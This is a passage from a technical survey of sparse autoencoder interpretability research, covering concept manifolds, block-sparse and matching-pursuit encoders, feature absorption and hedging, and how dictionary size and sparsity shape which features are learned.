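The F1 tests score latents one at a time, but several latents together may identify a concept that none of them isolates. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) determine when one latent can identify a concept and when several together can. They define a concept as a set of inputs and use its convex hull, the smallest region that contains the set and the straight line between any two of the region's points.

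A single ReLU latent can separate a concept from the rest of the data exactly when the concept's convex hull doesn't touch the convex hull of everything else. A group of latents can separate it by all being active at once, under the weaker condition that no other data lies inside the concept's hull or on its edge. Each latent contributes one flat boundary, and together these boundaries separate the concept from the other data.

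An inner cluster in the six-cluster data fails the first condition but meets the second. A concept that surrounds another fails both. For example, if the activations for other animals surround those for dogs, no group of ReLU latents can pick out the other animals without including dogs.

Even when a group of latents can fence off a region, it may take many of them. For a smooth convex region in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues show that the error with q latents falls at least as fast as q raised to the power −2/(r − 1). By this formula, doubling the number of latents halves the error in three dimensions but reduces it by only about 13 per cent in eleven. These theorems show which groups of latents could exist, but they don't show whether training finds them.

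In tests on clusters of points in the plane, trained ReLU and TopK SAEs both identified a concept surrounded by others better with several latents than with one. The ReLU SAE's F1 score rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven, and the TopK SAE's rose from 0.441 with one to 0.958 with three. On image data, using five ReLU latents instead of one raised the score for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. The gain was smaller for one-star ratings in sentences from Yelp reviews, where using three ReLU latents raised the score from 0.541 to 0.590.

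Of the 15 concepts tested (ten image classes and five star ratings), 13 had their best ReLU score with a group of latents, but 12 had their best overall score with a single TopK latent. TopK latents compete, so the others set some of the boundaries of each one's receptive field, which can consist of several pieces. The low ReLU scores that Hindupur and colleagues report on surrounded clusters therefore reflect a real limit on single latents, but groups may provide some of the missing information.

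Zhang and colleagues also searched 36 SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B for latents that represent a token's first letter. For each letter, they chose the most selective latent that was active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with it. The tokens that activated the latent closely matched those beginning with the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. One latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to represent something like "this letter near the start". A latent can therefore have a consistent meaning that differs from the concept a researcher is testing.

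### Curved features

The designs described so far differ in when a latent is active, but an active latent always contributes a multiple of one fixed atom. This suits features that are single directions better than it suits the weekday circle, which lies in a plane and isn't contained in any single direction.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied what SAEs do with such shapes, which they call manifolds, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They found curved arrangements of days, colours, ages and temperatures in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation smoothly from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, also changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does.

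An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways. In compact capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the space that contains the manifold, and their coefficients give the position on it. Two perpendicular atoms are enough for a circle centered on the origin if coefficients can be negative, and three atoms 120 degrees apart are enough if they can't. In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the manifold, such as one latent for each day of the week. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping parts, and the combination that is active changes along the manifold. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that reconstruction can succeed in all three cases.

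Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures a manifold compactly if three conditions hold: the manifold lies in an r-dimensional space that r of the dictionary's atoms span exactly, the reconstruction error is small, and the cosine similarity between any two atoms is below 1/(2r − 1). That limit is 1/3 for a plane and 1/5 for three dimensions. The theorem does not cover the quick encoder that an SAE uses.

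In an experiment with sums of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, a TopK SAE came closest to compact capture at k = 4 and did worse at smaller and larger k. ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs were tested on Llama 3.1 8B. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents across a batch, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size together. None of the five designs achieved compact capture. They needed many more latents than a manifold has dimensions to describe it as well as they could.

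An SAE can divide one shape into several apparent features. Among the latents that covered the years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. For the days of the week, the divisions also reflected the SAE's design. TopK latents divided the space by angle and ReLU latents by flat boundaries, as the projection account predicts.

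Grouping the latents afterwards can recover some manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to estimate how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together or apart after accounting for the other latents. Latents that shatter a manifold rarely fire together, so a strong tendency to be active apart can also suggest that two latents belong to the same manifold. The method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a previously unknown one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

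Engels and colleagues had used cosine similarity between atoms to find the weekday circle, but it failed to group the latents in a small comparison with three manifolds and three latents for each. Atoms that together span a space can be perpendicular, in which case their cosine similarity is zero. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups harder to identify.

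### Blocks of directions

Another option is to make the unit larger. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced the block-sparse featurizer, in which each unit is a block of b atoms. The basic version computes b coefficients for every block, keeps the k blocks whose coefficient vectors are longest, and sets the others to zero. Within an active block, all b coefficients can vary freely and be negative. The length of a block's coefficient vector shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows where on the manifold the input lies.

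Fel and colleagues tested this on sums of known lines and curved shapes. For each shape, they measured how much of its variance the best-matching unit reconstructed. Three versions of the block design averaged between 93 and 97 per cent, against about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. The mixture of factor analyzers that Shafran and colleagues used averaged 38 per cent. That model treats each activation as coming from one cloud, whereas this data adds several shapes together. Changing it to add the clouds' contributions raised the figure to 88 per cent. The data came from the process that the block design assumes, so the result shows the method works when its assumption is true.

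There is no list of correct shapes for real activations, and reconstruction always improves with larger blocks. Fel and colleagues therefore measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy, including the bits needed to identify the active units. Identifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, whereas identifying 30 active latents out of 3,000 takes about 239, although both use 30 coefficients. Larger blocks reduce the number of bits needed for identification but can require more coefficients than the feature needs.

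On the image model DINOv3, blocks of two to four atoms gave the shortest descriptions, which were shorter than those from ordinary SAEs. Even with 16 atoms available, the average block used only about three dimensions.

An older image model, InceptionV1, has neurons that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents cover most of the orientations these neurons miss, but still split the orientations among many latents. A single block covered all 360 degrees. Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features come from the SAE, not the network.

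*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) independently tested the design on 128 known features, half of them lines and half curved. Blocks recovered 77 per cent of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36 per cent for single SAE latents. Grouping the SAE latents after training raised their figure to as much as 65 per cent, or 59 per cent when the features tended to occur together. Much of the advantage therefore comes from reading directions in groups, whether they are grouped during or after training.

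The block design also split some features between two blocks, usually along nearly perpendicular directions. This happened even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Jerpelea and Ananthram think both blocks start to fit the same feature early in training, and each then specialises in what the other misses. They added a rule that makes overlapping blocks compete, which increased the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent.

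A fixed block size again assumes that all features have the same dimension, an assumption similar to TopK's. With three-dimensional blocks, one block sometimes combined three unrelated linear features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but the larger blocks were selected too often. When they corrected for size, the smallest blocks were selected too often instead. The right assignment of features to blocks would have given a lower loss, but training did not find it.

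### Atoms that overlap

A one-pass encoder has difficulty with atoms that point in similar directions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) explains that one-pass recovery is guaranteed only if every pair of atoms overlaps only slightly. Otherwise, an inactive atom can get a high score because it resembles an active one.

Suppose the atoms are (1,0), (0.8,0.6) and (0,1), and the activation is (2,0.5), which is 2 times the first plus 0.5 times the third. Projecting the activation onto the atoms gives 2, 1.9 and 0.5. An encoder that keeps the two largest numbers therefore selects the first and second atoms, although the activation was made from the first and third.

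Matching pursuit, a method from signal processing, selects atoms one at a time:

1. It finds the atom with the largest projection, here the first, and records its coefficient, 2.
2. It subtracts that atom's contribution, which leaves (0,0.5).
3. It projects what remains onto all the atoms, which now gives 0, 0.3 and 0.5, and selects the third.

This recovers the correct code. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds an SAE called MP-SAE around this procedure. It is intended for hierarchies, in which a general concept's direction is perpendicular to those of its subtypes, while the directions of related subtypes may overlap.

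The paper's synthetic test used 20 concepts, of which 11 were general and nine were subtypes, with three subtypes under each of three general concepts. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs preserved the overlap between related subtypes but mixed subtypes with their general concepts. A Matryoshka SAE kept these two levels separate but distorted the relations between subtypes. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of relation when the overlap was low or moderate. With high overlap it did worse on both, and eventually preserved the separation between levels while distorting the relations within them.

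On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that the atoms in MP-SAE's dictionary overlapped more than those in the one-pass designs' dictionaries, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. The first atoms it selected tended to resemble whole digits, and the later ones added pen strokes.

The choice of encoder can also change what researchers conclude about a model. CLIP is an image model that places pictures and captions in a shared space. Most latents from standard SAEs responded to only one of the two, which suggests that CLIP represents them separately. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, many MP-SAE latents responded to both. This may be because the first steps remove what is specific to pictures or captions, making it easier for later steps to find what they share. MP-SAE also reconstructed activations better than the other designs at equal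 sparsity in all four vision models tested, but this alone doesn't show that its shared latents are correct.

Matching pursuit is limited because it never reconsiders an earlier choice. If the activation in the example is (2,1), the second atom has the largest projection, 2.2, so the method selects it first. An error remains after two steps, although the first and third atoms together would reconstruct the activation perfectly. MP-SAE also assumes that each new feature is roughly perpendicular to what earlier steps have explained. *From Flat to Hierarchical* warns that this assumption may fit poorly when concepts are not hierarchical.

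### Tokens in sequence

All of these designs analyse each activation separately, even though the tokens in a text depend on one another. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this as a statistical assumption. A sparsity penalty acts like a prior belief about which codes are likely, with the probability of a code z proportional to exp(−λR(z)). An SAE adds up the penalties for all the tokens, and adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities:

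exp(−λR(z₁) − λR(z₂) − …) = exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × …

A product of this kind treats the codes as independent and gives every factor the same form. The objective therefore assumes that the concepts active on one token don't help predict those active on the next, and that the number of active concepts has the same distribution throughout a text.

Lubana and colleagues found that language model activations vary in more dimensions as a text continues. They also found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of an activation's variance. If activations vary in k or more dimensions, a TopK SAE, which uses only k latents per input, must sometimes activate different latents for almost identical activations to keep its error low.

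Temporal Feature Analysis divides each activation into two parts. An attention mechanism estimates the predictable part from earlier tokens, and a standard SAE encodes the remainder, called the novel part. The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel part, so the predictable part can stay similar across many tokens.

On Gemma 2 2B, this method reconstructed activations about as well as the best standard SAEs, but its codes contained different information. The researchers separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing signals and compared each signal with the codes on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The predictable codes scored 0.75 with the slow signal. Standard SAE codes scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow signal and 0.54 with the fast one.

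In 50 synthetic stories, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. Standard SAE codes showed little such difference. In a separate story, they grouped tokens mainly by word, for example putting occurrences of "and" together.

Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb and "the old" are the people operating the boat. Clustering the predictable codes gave the correct structure, while clustering standard SAE codes gave the misleading structure that treats "old man" as a unit. A researcher using only the standard codes might wrongly conclude that the model had misread the sentence.

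The independence assumption is a preference rather than a strict constraint. A standard SAE latent can stay active for many tokens in a row if that helps reconstruct the activations, but the objective does not reward this continuity. Temporal Feature Analysis computes some of its codes from earlier tokens, and such codes tend to change slowly, so part of the contrast in the tests follows from how the method is built. The method still assumes that the novel parts are independent across tokens, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may also be false.

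## How do dictionary size and sparsity decide how fine the features are?

Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size before training. They also set its sparsity level (L0, the average number of latents active on an input), either directly or through the strength of a penalty. Larger dictionaries include concepts that smaller ones miss, but they also split broad concepts into narrow ones and combine separate concepts, because splitting and combining both reduce the number of active latents. Dictionaries that are too small or too sparse mix features that occur together. All of this can happen even if the network's own features are perfectly linear and sparse.

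### Colours and shapes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs two active latents to reconstruct a blue square. With nine latents, it can instead have one for each combination and reconstruct the blue square using only the "blue square" latent.

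Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each input contains one colour and one shape at strength 1. Both dictionaries then rebuild every input perfectly. With separate atoms, the code for a blue square has two coefficients of 1, so its L1 norm is 2. The combined atom must also have length 1, which makes it (blue + square)/√2. Its coefficient is √2, so the L1 norm is about 1.41. The combined atom therefore gives a code with a smaller L1 norm and one active latent instead of two.

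This saving is the same even if all nine combinations are equally common, so that an object's colour doesn't help predict its shape. A sparsity penalty would still favour a "blue square" latent even if the network computed colour and shape entirely separately.

Dictionary size limits how many combinations can have their own atom. Adding a seventh atom for blue squares to the six separate ones lowers the average number of active latents from 2 to about 1.89, and each further combination lowers it by the same amount. With fifteen atoms, the SAE could have one for each of the nine combinations, and the original six latents would never be active. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 combined atoms instead of 20 separate ones.

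Training a TopK SAE similarly favors combined latents when inputs contain more than k features, because using one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square" lets another latent be active.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find units that are unique, complete and atomic, meaning they can't be divided into smaller ones. Leask and colleagues call these canonical units. To test for completeness, they developed stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error.

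"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. For each latent in the larger SAE of a pair, the paper finds the most similar latent in the smaller one. When the cosine similarity between the two was below 0.7, adding the larger SAE's latent to the smaller SAE usually reduced the reconstruction error, so the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. The paper calls these "novel latents".

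Adding a latent from the larger SAE with a higher similarity to a latent in the smaller SAE usually increased the error, because the stitched SAE then represented the same information twice. These reconstruction latents can instead replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. This almost always reduced the number of active latents, which suggests that the larger SAE represents the same information more sparsely.

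Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all these latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. Between SAEs of equal size, 94 per cent of latents had a close counterpart, so differences between training runs explain little of the mismatch. Templeton and colleagues also report a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large a dictionary must be to have a latent for it.

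Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE, as expected if they combine those latents. In the example above, the "blue square" atom has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". The cut-off of 0.7 is a rule of thumb, and the researchers used 0.4 for a pair of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

### Splitting "Einstein"

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the atoms of another SAE. One meta-SAE described the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each atom. It divided an "Einstein" latent into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It divided a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

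The researchers gave a language model descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Many latents in the large SAE are therefore approximately combinations of latents from a smaller one.

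This is good evidence that the atoms of large SAEs have interpretable parts, but weaker evidence that those parts are the network's real units. A meta-SAE is also an SAE, so its chosen size and sparsity affect which parts it finds. It also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the atoms, and some of the unexplained variance may be specific to Einstein.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. In their tests, the best size for detecting a labelled concept with one latent varied between data sets. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they did not study very large SAEs.

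### When a narrow latent takes over from a broad one

Many features form a hierarchy in which the narrow feature never occurs without the broad one. Every comma is a punctuation mark, for example, whereas colours and shapes can occur in any combination. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives an example of feature splitting in which separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a "punctuation mark" latent. Each narrower latent's decoder direction then includes the punctuation direction, but no latent represents punctuation in general.

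In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but has gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, explain the mechanism with the word "short". Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. Another word beginning with S contributes s, while "short" contributes s + t. A latent for each direction would mean two active latents on "short". The following SAE needs only one:

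| Latent | Encoder row | Atom | Activation on s | Activation on s + t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | s − t | s | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" | √2 t | (s + t)/√2 | 0 | √2 |

It rebuilds both inputs perfectly, and the L1 penalty for "short" falls from 2 to 1.41, as it did for the blue square. But here the reduction requires no extra atoms, because t never occurs without s. Absorption can therefore happen even when the dictionary has exactly as many latents as features.

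Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment with four perpendicular features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE showed absorption in that pair and still recovered the other two.

They then tested language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, using a token's first letter as a broad feature because the correct label is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations, and compared it with the best-matching SAE latent. In one SAE, a latent for words beginning with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead.

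The "short" latent's atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the atom, so the model was using the "starts with S" information inside the "short" latent.

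Chanin and colleagues also found splitting, such as separate latents for words beginning with lower-case and upper-case L. Splitting is a smaller problem because a researcher can easily identify the two latents and use them together. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent's strongest examples all fit its apparent meaning. They warn that absorption matters most when researchers need a latent to detect every case of a behaviour, such as deception.

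Absorption occurred in every SAE tested and was more common in larger and sparser ones. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the broad latent is completely inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. But larger dictionaries might not always make absorption worse. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts that medium-sized dictionaries lose the broad feature and sufficiently large ones recover it.

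A stronger sparsity penalty can also have the opposite effect and make features coarser. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers families such as fruit, whose members include apple, banana and pear. Suppose c members are active at once, and each has a distinctive part of length α in addition to the direction they share. With a penalty of λ per active latent, separate latents for the members cost λc. A single latent for the shared direction costs λ but leaves an error of α²c. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

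λ > α²c/(c − 1)

With three active members and α = 0.5, this happens when λ is above 0.375. With only one active member, the shared latent never gives a lower loss than the narrow ones. Zhang also calls this absorption, although here the broad latent replaces the narrow ones. The atoms of SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m followed the ordering the formula predicts, including for word families Zhang had not used to select the measure.

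### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that there is a correct L0 for an SAE and that a lower L0 produces incorrect latents. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which treats any sufficiently low L0 as equally valid.

The toy layer, with "music" at (1,0), "French" at (0,1) and French music at (1,1), shows why. Suppose an SAE has two latents and no offsets, and only one latent can be active at a time. With "music" and "French" as its atoms, the error is 0 on the first two points and 1 on (1,1). Tilting the "music" atom one degree towards "French" lowers the error on (1,1) by about 0.035 and adds only 0.0003 on (1,0). The best tilt is about 32 degrees, which turns the atom into (0.85, 0.53) and reduces the total error from 1 to 0.38, so the SAE has a lower error with this mixed atom than with the correct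 one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result for data made from perpendicular features. If L0 is below the true number of active features, small changes to the correct dictionary can always reduce the error. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

They tested this with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all 50. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, yet the SAE's error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary at the same L0. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct. Researchers who compared dictionaries by plotting error against sparsity would therefore reject the correct one at low L0.

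A latent can also mix features that rarely occur together, but with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature. Steering a model with such a latent would change both concepts at once.

Starting training with too many active latents did less lasting damage than starting with too few. The SAE found the correct features when L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents remained wrong when L0 rose from 2 to 11.

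In a language model, the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms, because atoms that share unwanted components point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small sets of latents also detected labelled concepts best at roughly that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

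The agreement between these two measures is good evidence that very low values are harmful, but it doesn't establish that 200 is correct. The similarity curve for Gemma was almost flat over a wide range. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, so one setting may not suit every feature. The measure also relies on the true features being nearly perpendicular, which isn't true of neighbouring points on a curved feature such as the weekday circle.

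### Too few latents

Mixing also occurs when the dictionary is too small to have a latent for every feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging and demonstrates it with two perpendicular features and one latent. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, on a fifth of the first feature's inputs, the latent combined them in a ratio of about four to one. A latent for the first feature alone would be easier to interpret, but the mixture has a lower reconstruction error.

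A stronger L1 penalty did not help in this case, because adding the second feature never makes the latent active on more inputs. The stronger penalty did prevent hedging when the features were only weakly correlated and could occur separately. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty again made no difference. An SAE with two latents recovered both correlated features, but in a strict hierarchy the extra latent leads to absorption instead.

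| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Features with their own latent | both | only one |
| Effect on the latents | gaps in the broad latent, and a broad component in the narrow atom | the same unwanted component in a latent's encoder row and atom |
| Relationship required | hierarchy | any correlation |
| Worse in | larger dictionaries | smaller dictionaries |

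To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. An old atom that had contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how much the old atoms changed along the new ones and subtracted the change expected along random directions. Hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

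In one case examined closely, a newly added latent responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to stylesheets. The old latent had apparently contained part of the narrower concept.

### The price of separate features

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) analyse mixing as a trade-off between three quantities. Rate is the average number of active latents, and distortion is the squared reconstruction error. Polysemanticity measures how far the atoms are from the true features, as 1 minus each atom's highest squared cosine similarity with any true feature, averaged over the dictionary. An atom that matches one true feature scores 0, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular features scores 0.5.

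Their most general theorem is that requiring purer atoms can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a stricter requirement leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. The theorem leaves open whether the requirement makes rate or distortion worse, and by how much, which depends on the data.

The calculation assumes that features are perpendicular and either absent or present at strength 1, and that atoms contain each feature either fully or not at all. For an SAE with only pure atoms, rate plus distortion then equals the average number of features in an input. If inputs contain three features on average and two latents are active, the error is 1. A combined atom can lower this sum because a single active latent can account for two features.

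Suppose there are three features but only two latents, both of which can be active at once. The best pure dictionary leaves out the rarest feature, A. We can instead replace the latent for B with one for "A and B", which is active only when both are present. This reduces error when A and B occur together but increases it when B occurs without A, so the combined latent gives lower error overall if B occurs with A more often than without it.

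This condition differs from correlation. If A and B each occur on 60 per cent of inputs and are independent, they occur together on 36 per cent, while B occurs without A on 24 per cent. A combined atom is then better, even though A and B are uncorrelated. If each occurs on 1 per cent of inputs and they occur together on 0.4 per cent, their correlation is about 0.4, but separate atoms are better. In the toy layer, music and French occur together on a third of inputs, less than the four ninths expected by chance, yet the best code with one active latent mixes them positively.

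Mencattini and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is a problem of the data, and that reducing it without increasing rate or distortion requires different training data, not a better architecture or optimiser. Their exact conditions depend on atoms being all-or-nothing, but real atoms can tilt slightly, and in the toy layer even a one-degree tilt reduced the error. Their conclusion also doesn't rule out architectures that produce purer latents with slightly higher error.

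They used the theorem to check nine common measures of SAE quality on SAEs for Gemma. If one SAE has fewer active latents and a lower error than another, they expect its latents to be less pure. Automated interpretability scores, which test how accurately written descriptions predict when latents are active, contradicted this in 89 per cent of such pairs of SAEs. But the theorem concerns only the best possible SAEs. A trained SAE can have more active latents, a higher error and less pure latents than another, so a contradicted pair doesn't prove that the measure is wrong.

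### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep broad and narrow features in the same dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues arranged 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B into five nested dictionaries, consisting of the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. Each dictionary must rebuild the activation without help from the latents outside it, and training minimises the sum of their errors:

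Σᵢ ‖x − x̂ᵢ‖²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the i-th dictionary.

This penalizes absorption, because a gap in the broad latent now increases the error. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is only in a larger one. On the word "short", whose activation is s + t, the smallest dictionary has an error of 1 if its S latent is active, because only t is missing, and an error of 2 if it is inactive.

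The table compares this design with a BatchTopK SAE of the same size, both with 40 active latents on average.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs were also much better at isolating a concept so that researchers could remove it without affecting others. On most measures they improved or stayed level as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, whereas other designs often got worse. Training them took about 50 per cent longer.

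For a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-words latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and one for female names without such gaps.

Most of the evidence on absorption comes from the first-letter task. *Tree SAE* (2026), a later hierarchical design, also uses this task to measure absorption and splitting, so it remains less certain how well these designs preserve broad features unrelated to spelling.

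The smallest nested dictionaries are also narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Hedging adds some of the narrow feature to the broad latent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts some, so the two effects can cancel. In a test with one broad feature and three narrow ones, weighting the inner dictionary's error a quarter as much as the outer dictionary's produced almost perfect latents.

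On Gemma 2 2B, giving each nested dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved most measures compared with both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs, while absorption stayed low. But one set of weights can't always balance the two effects for every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting does not guarantee the same broad latents at different sparsity levels.

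Nesting also favours hierarchy. This suits punctuation marks and commas, where one concept is broader than the other, but colours and shapes have no such order. If the smallest dictionary has room for all three colours and all three shapes, it can reconstruct every coloured shape, and the larger dictionaries gain nothing from adding "blue square". If it has room for only three latents, it could use them for the colours and leave the shapes to a larger dictionary. Colour would then appear more general than shape, although the network treats the two alike.

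## Which features does a limited dictionary leave out?

A dictionary with too few latents mostly leaves out features that are rare or weak in its training text. Reconstruction error is an average over inputs, so a small improvement on many inputs can outweigh a large one on a few. An SAE may therefore split a common feature across several latents and have none for a rare feature, even if the rare one matters more to the researcher.

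### Frequency times squared size

Suppose all features have perpendicular directions of length 1. If an SAE has no latent for feature i, its reconstruction lacks the term zᵢdᵢ, which adds zᵢ² to the squared error. Averaged over all inputs, leaving the feature out costs

pᵢ × (mean of zᵢ² when the feature is present)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain it. For nearly perpendicular features, this is approximately right. A feature with strength 3 on 1 per cent of inputs costs 0.09, as much as a feature with strength 1 on 9 per cent.

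Suppose one spare latent could be used either to split a broad feature or to represent a rare one. The broad feature is active on 10 per cent of inputs, and its existing latent leaves a squared error of 0.04 on each of them, perhaps because the feature has subtypes with slightly different directions. If splitting the feature removes that error, the average squared error falls by 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. The rare feature has strength 1, is present on 0.1 per cent of inputs and has no latent. Adding one lowers the average by only 0.001 × 1 = 0.001.

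The spare latent therefore goes to the split, although an input with the missing feature has 25 times as much error as an input with the broad one. The missing feature would get the latent only if it were present on more than 0.4 per cent of inputs or had a strength above 2. A sparsity penalty makes this less likely, because a latent for the missing feature adds to the penalty whenever it is active, while a split that replaces one active latent with another adds nothing to it.

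As with k-means, frequency alone can change the result. If the broad feature were active on 2 per cent of inputs instead of 10, splitting it would gain 0.0008, and the latent would represent the missing feature instead. But unlike k-means, an SAE can't reduce its reconstruction error by splitting a feature that always lies along one direction, however common it is, because one latent already reconstructs it perfectly.

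Tests on artificial data show the same preference. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When the features differed in frequency, every SAE design tested captured only the most frequent ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 known features, and assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent.

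### How common a concept must be

Templeton and colleagues measured the effect in Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in a sample resembling the SAEs' training text. To look for a concept's latent, they gave the model a phrase naming the concept and selected the five latents most active on its last token. Claude then described these latents, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

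Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents (those active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens). This cut-off was similar across the four categories of concepts.

| Latents in the dictionary | Never active in the sample | Live latents | 1 divided by live latents |
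|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

Zipf's law may explain the pattern. In many collections, the nth most common item is about n times rarer than the most common one. If N live latents cover roughly the N most common concepts, the rarest concept covered has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

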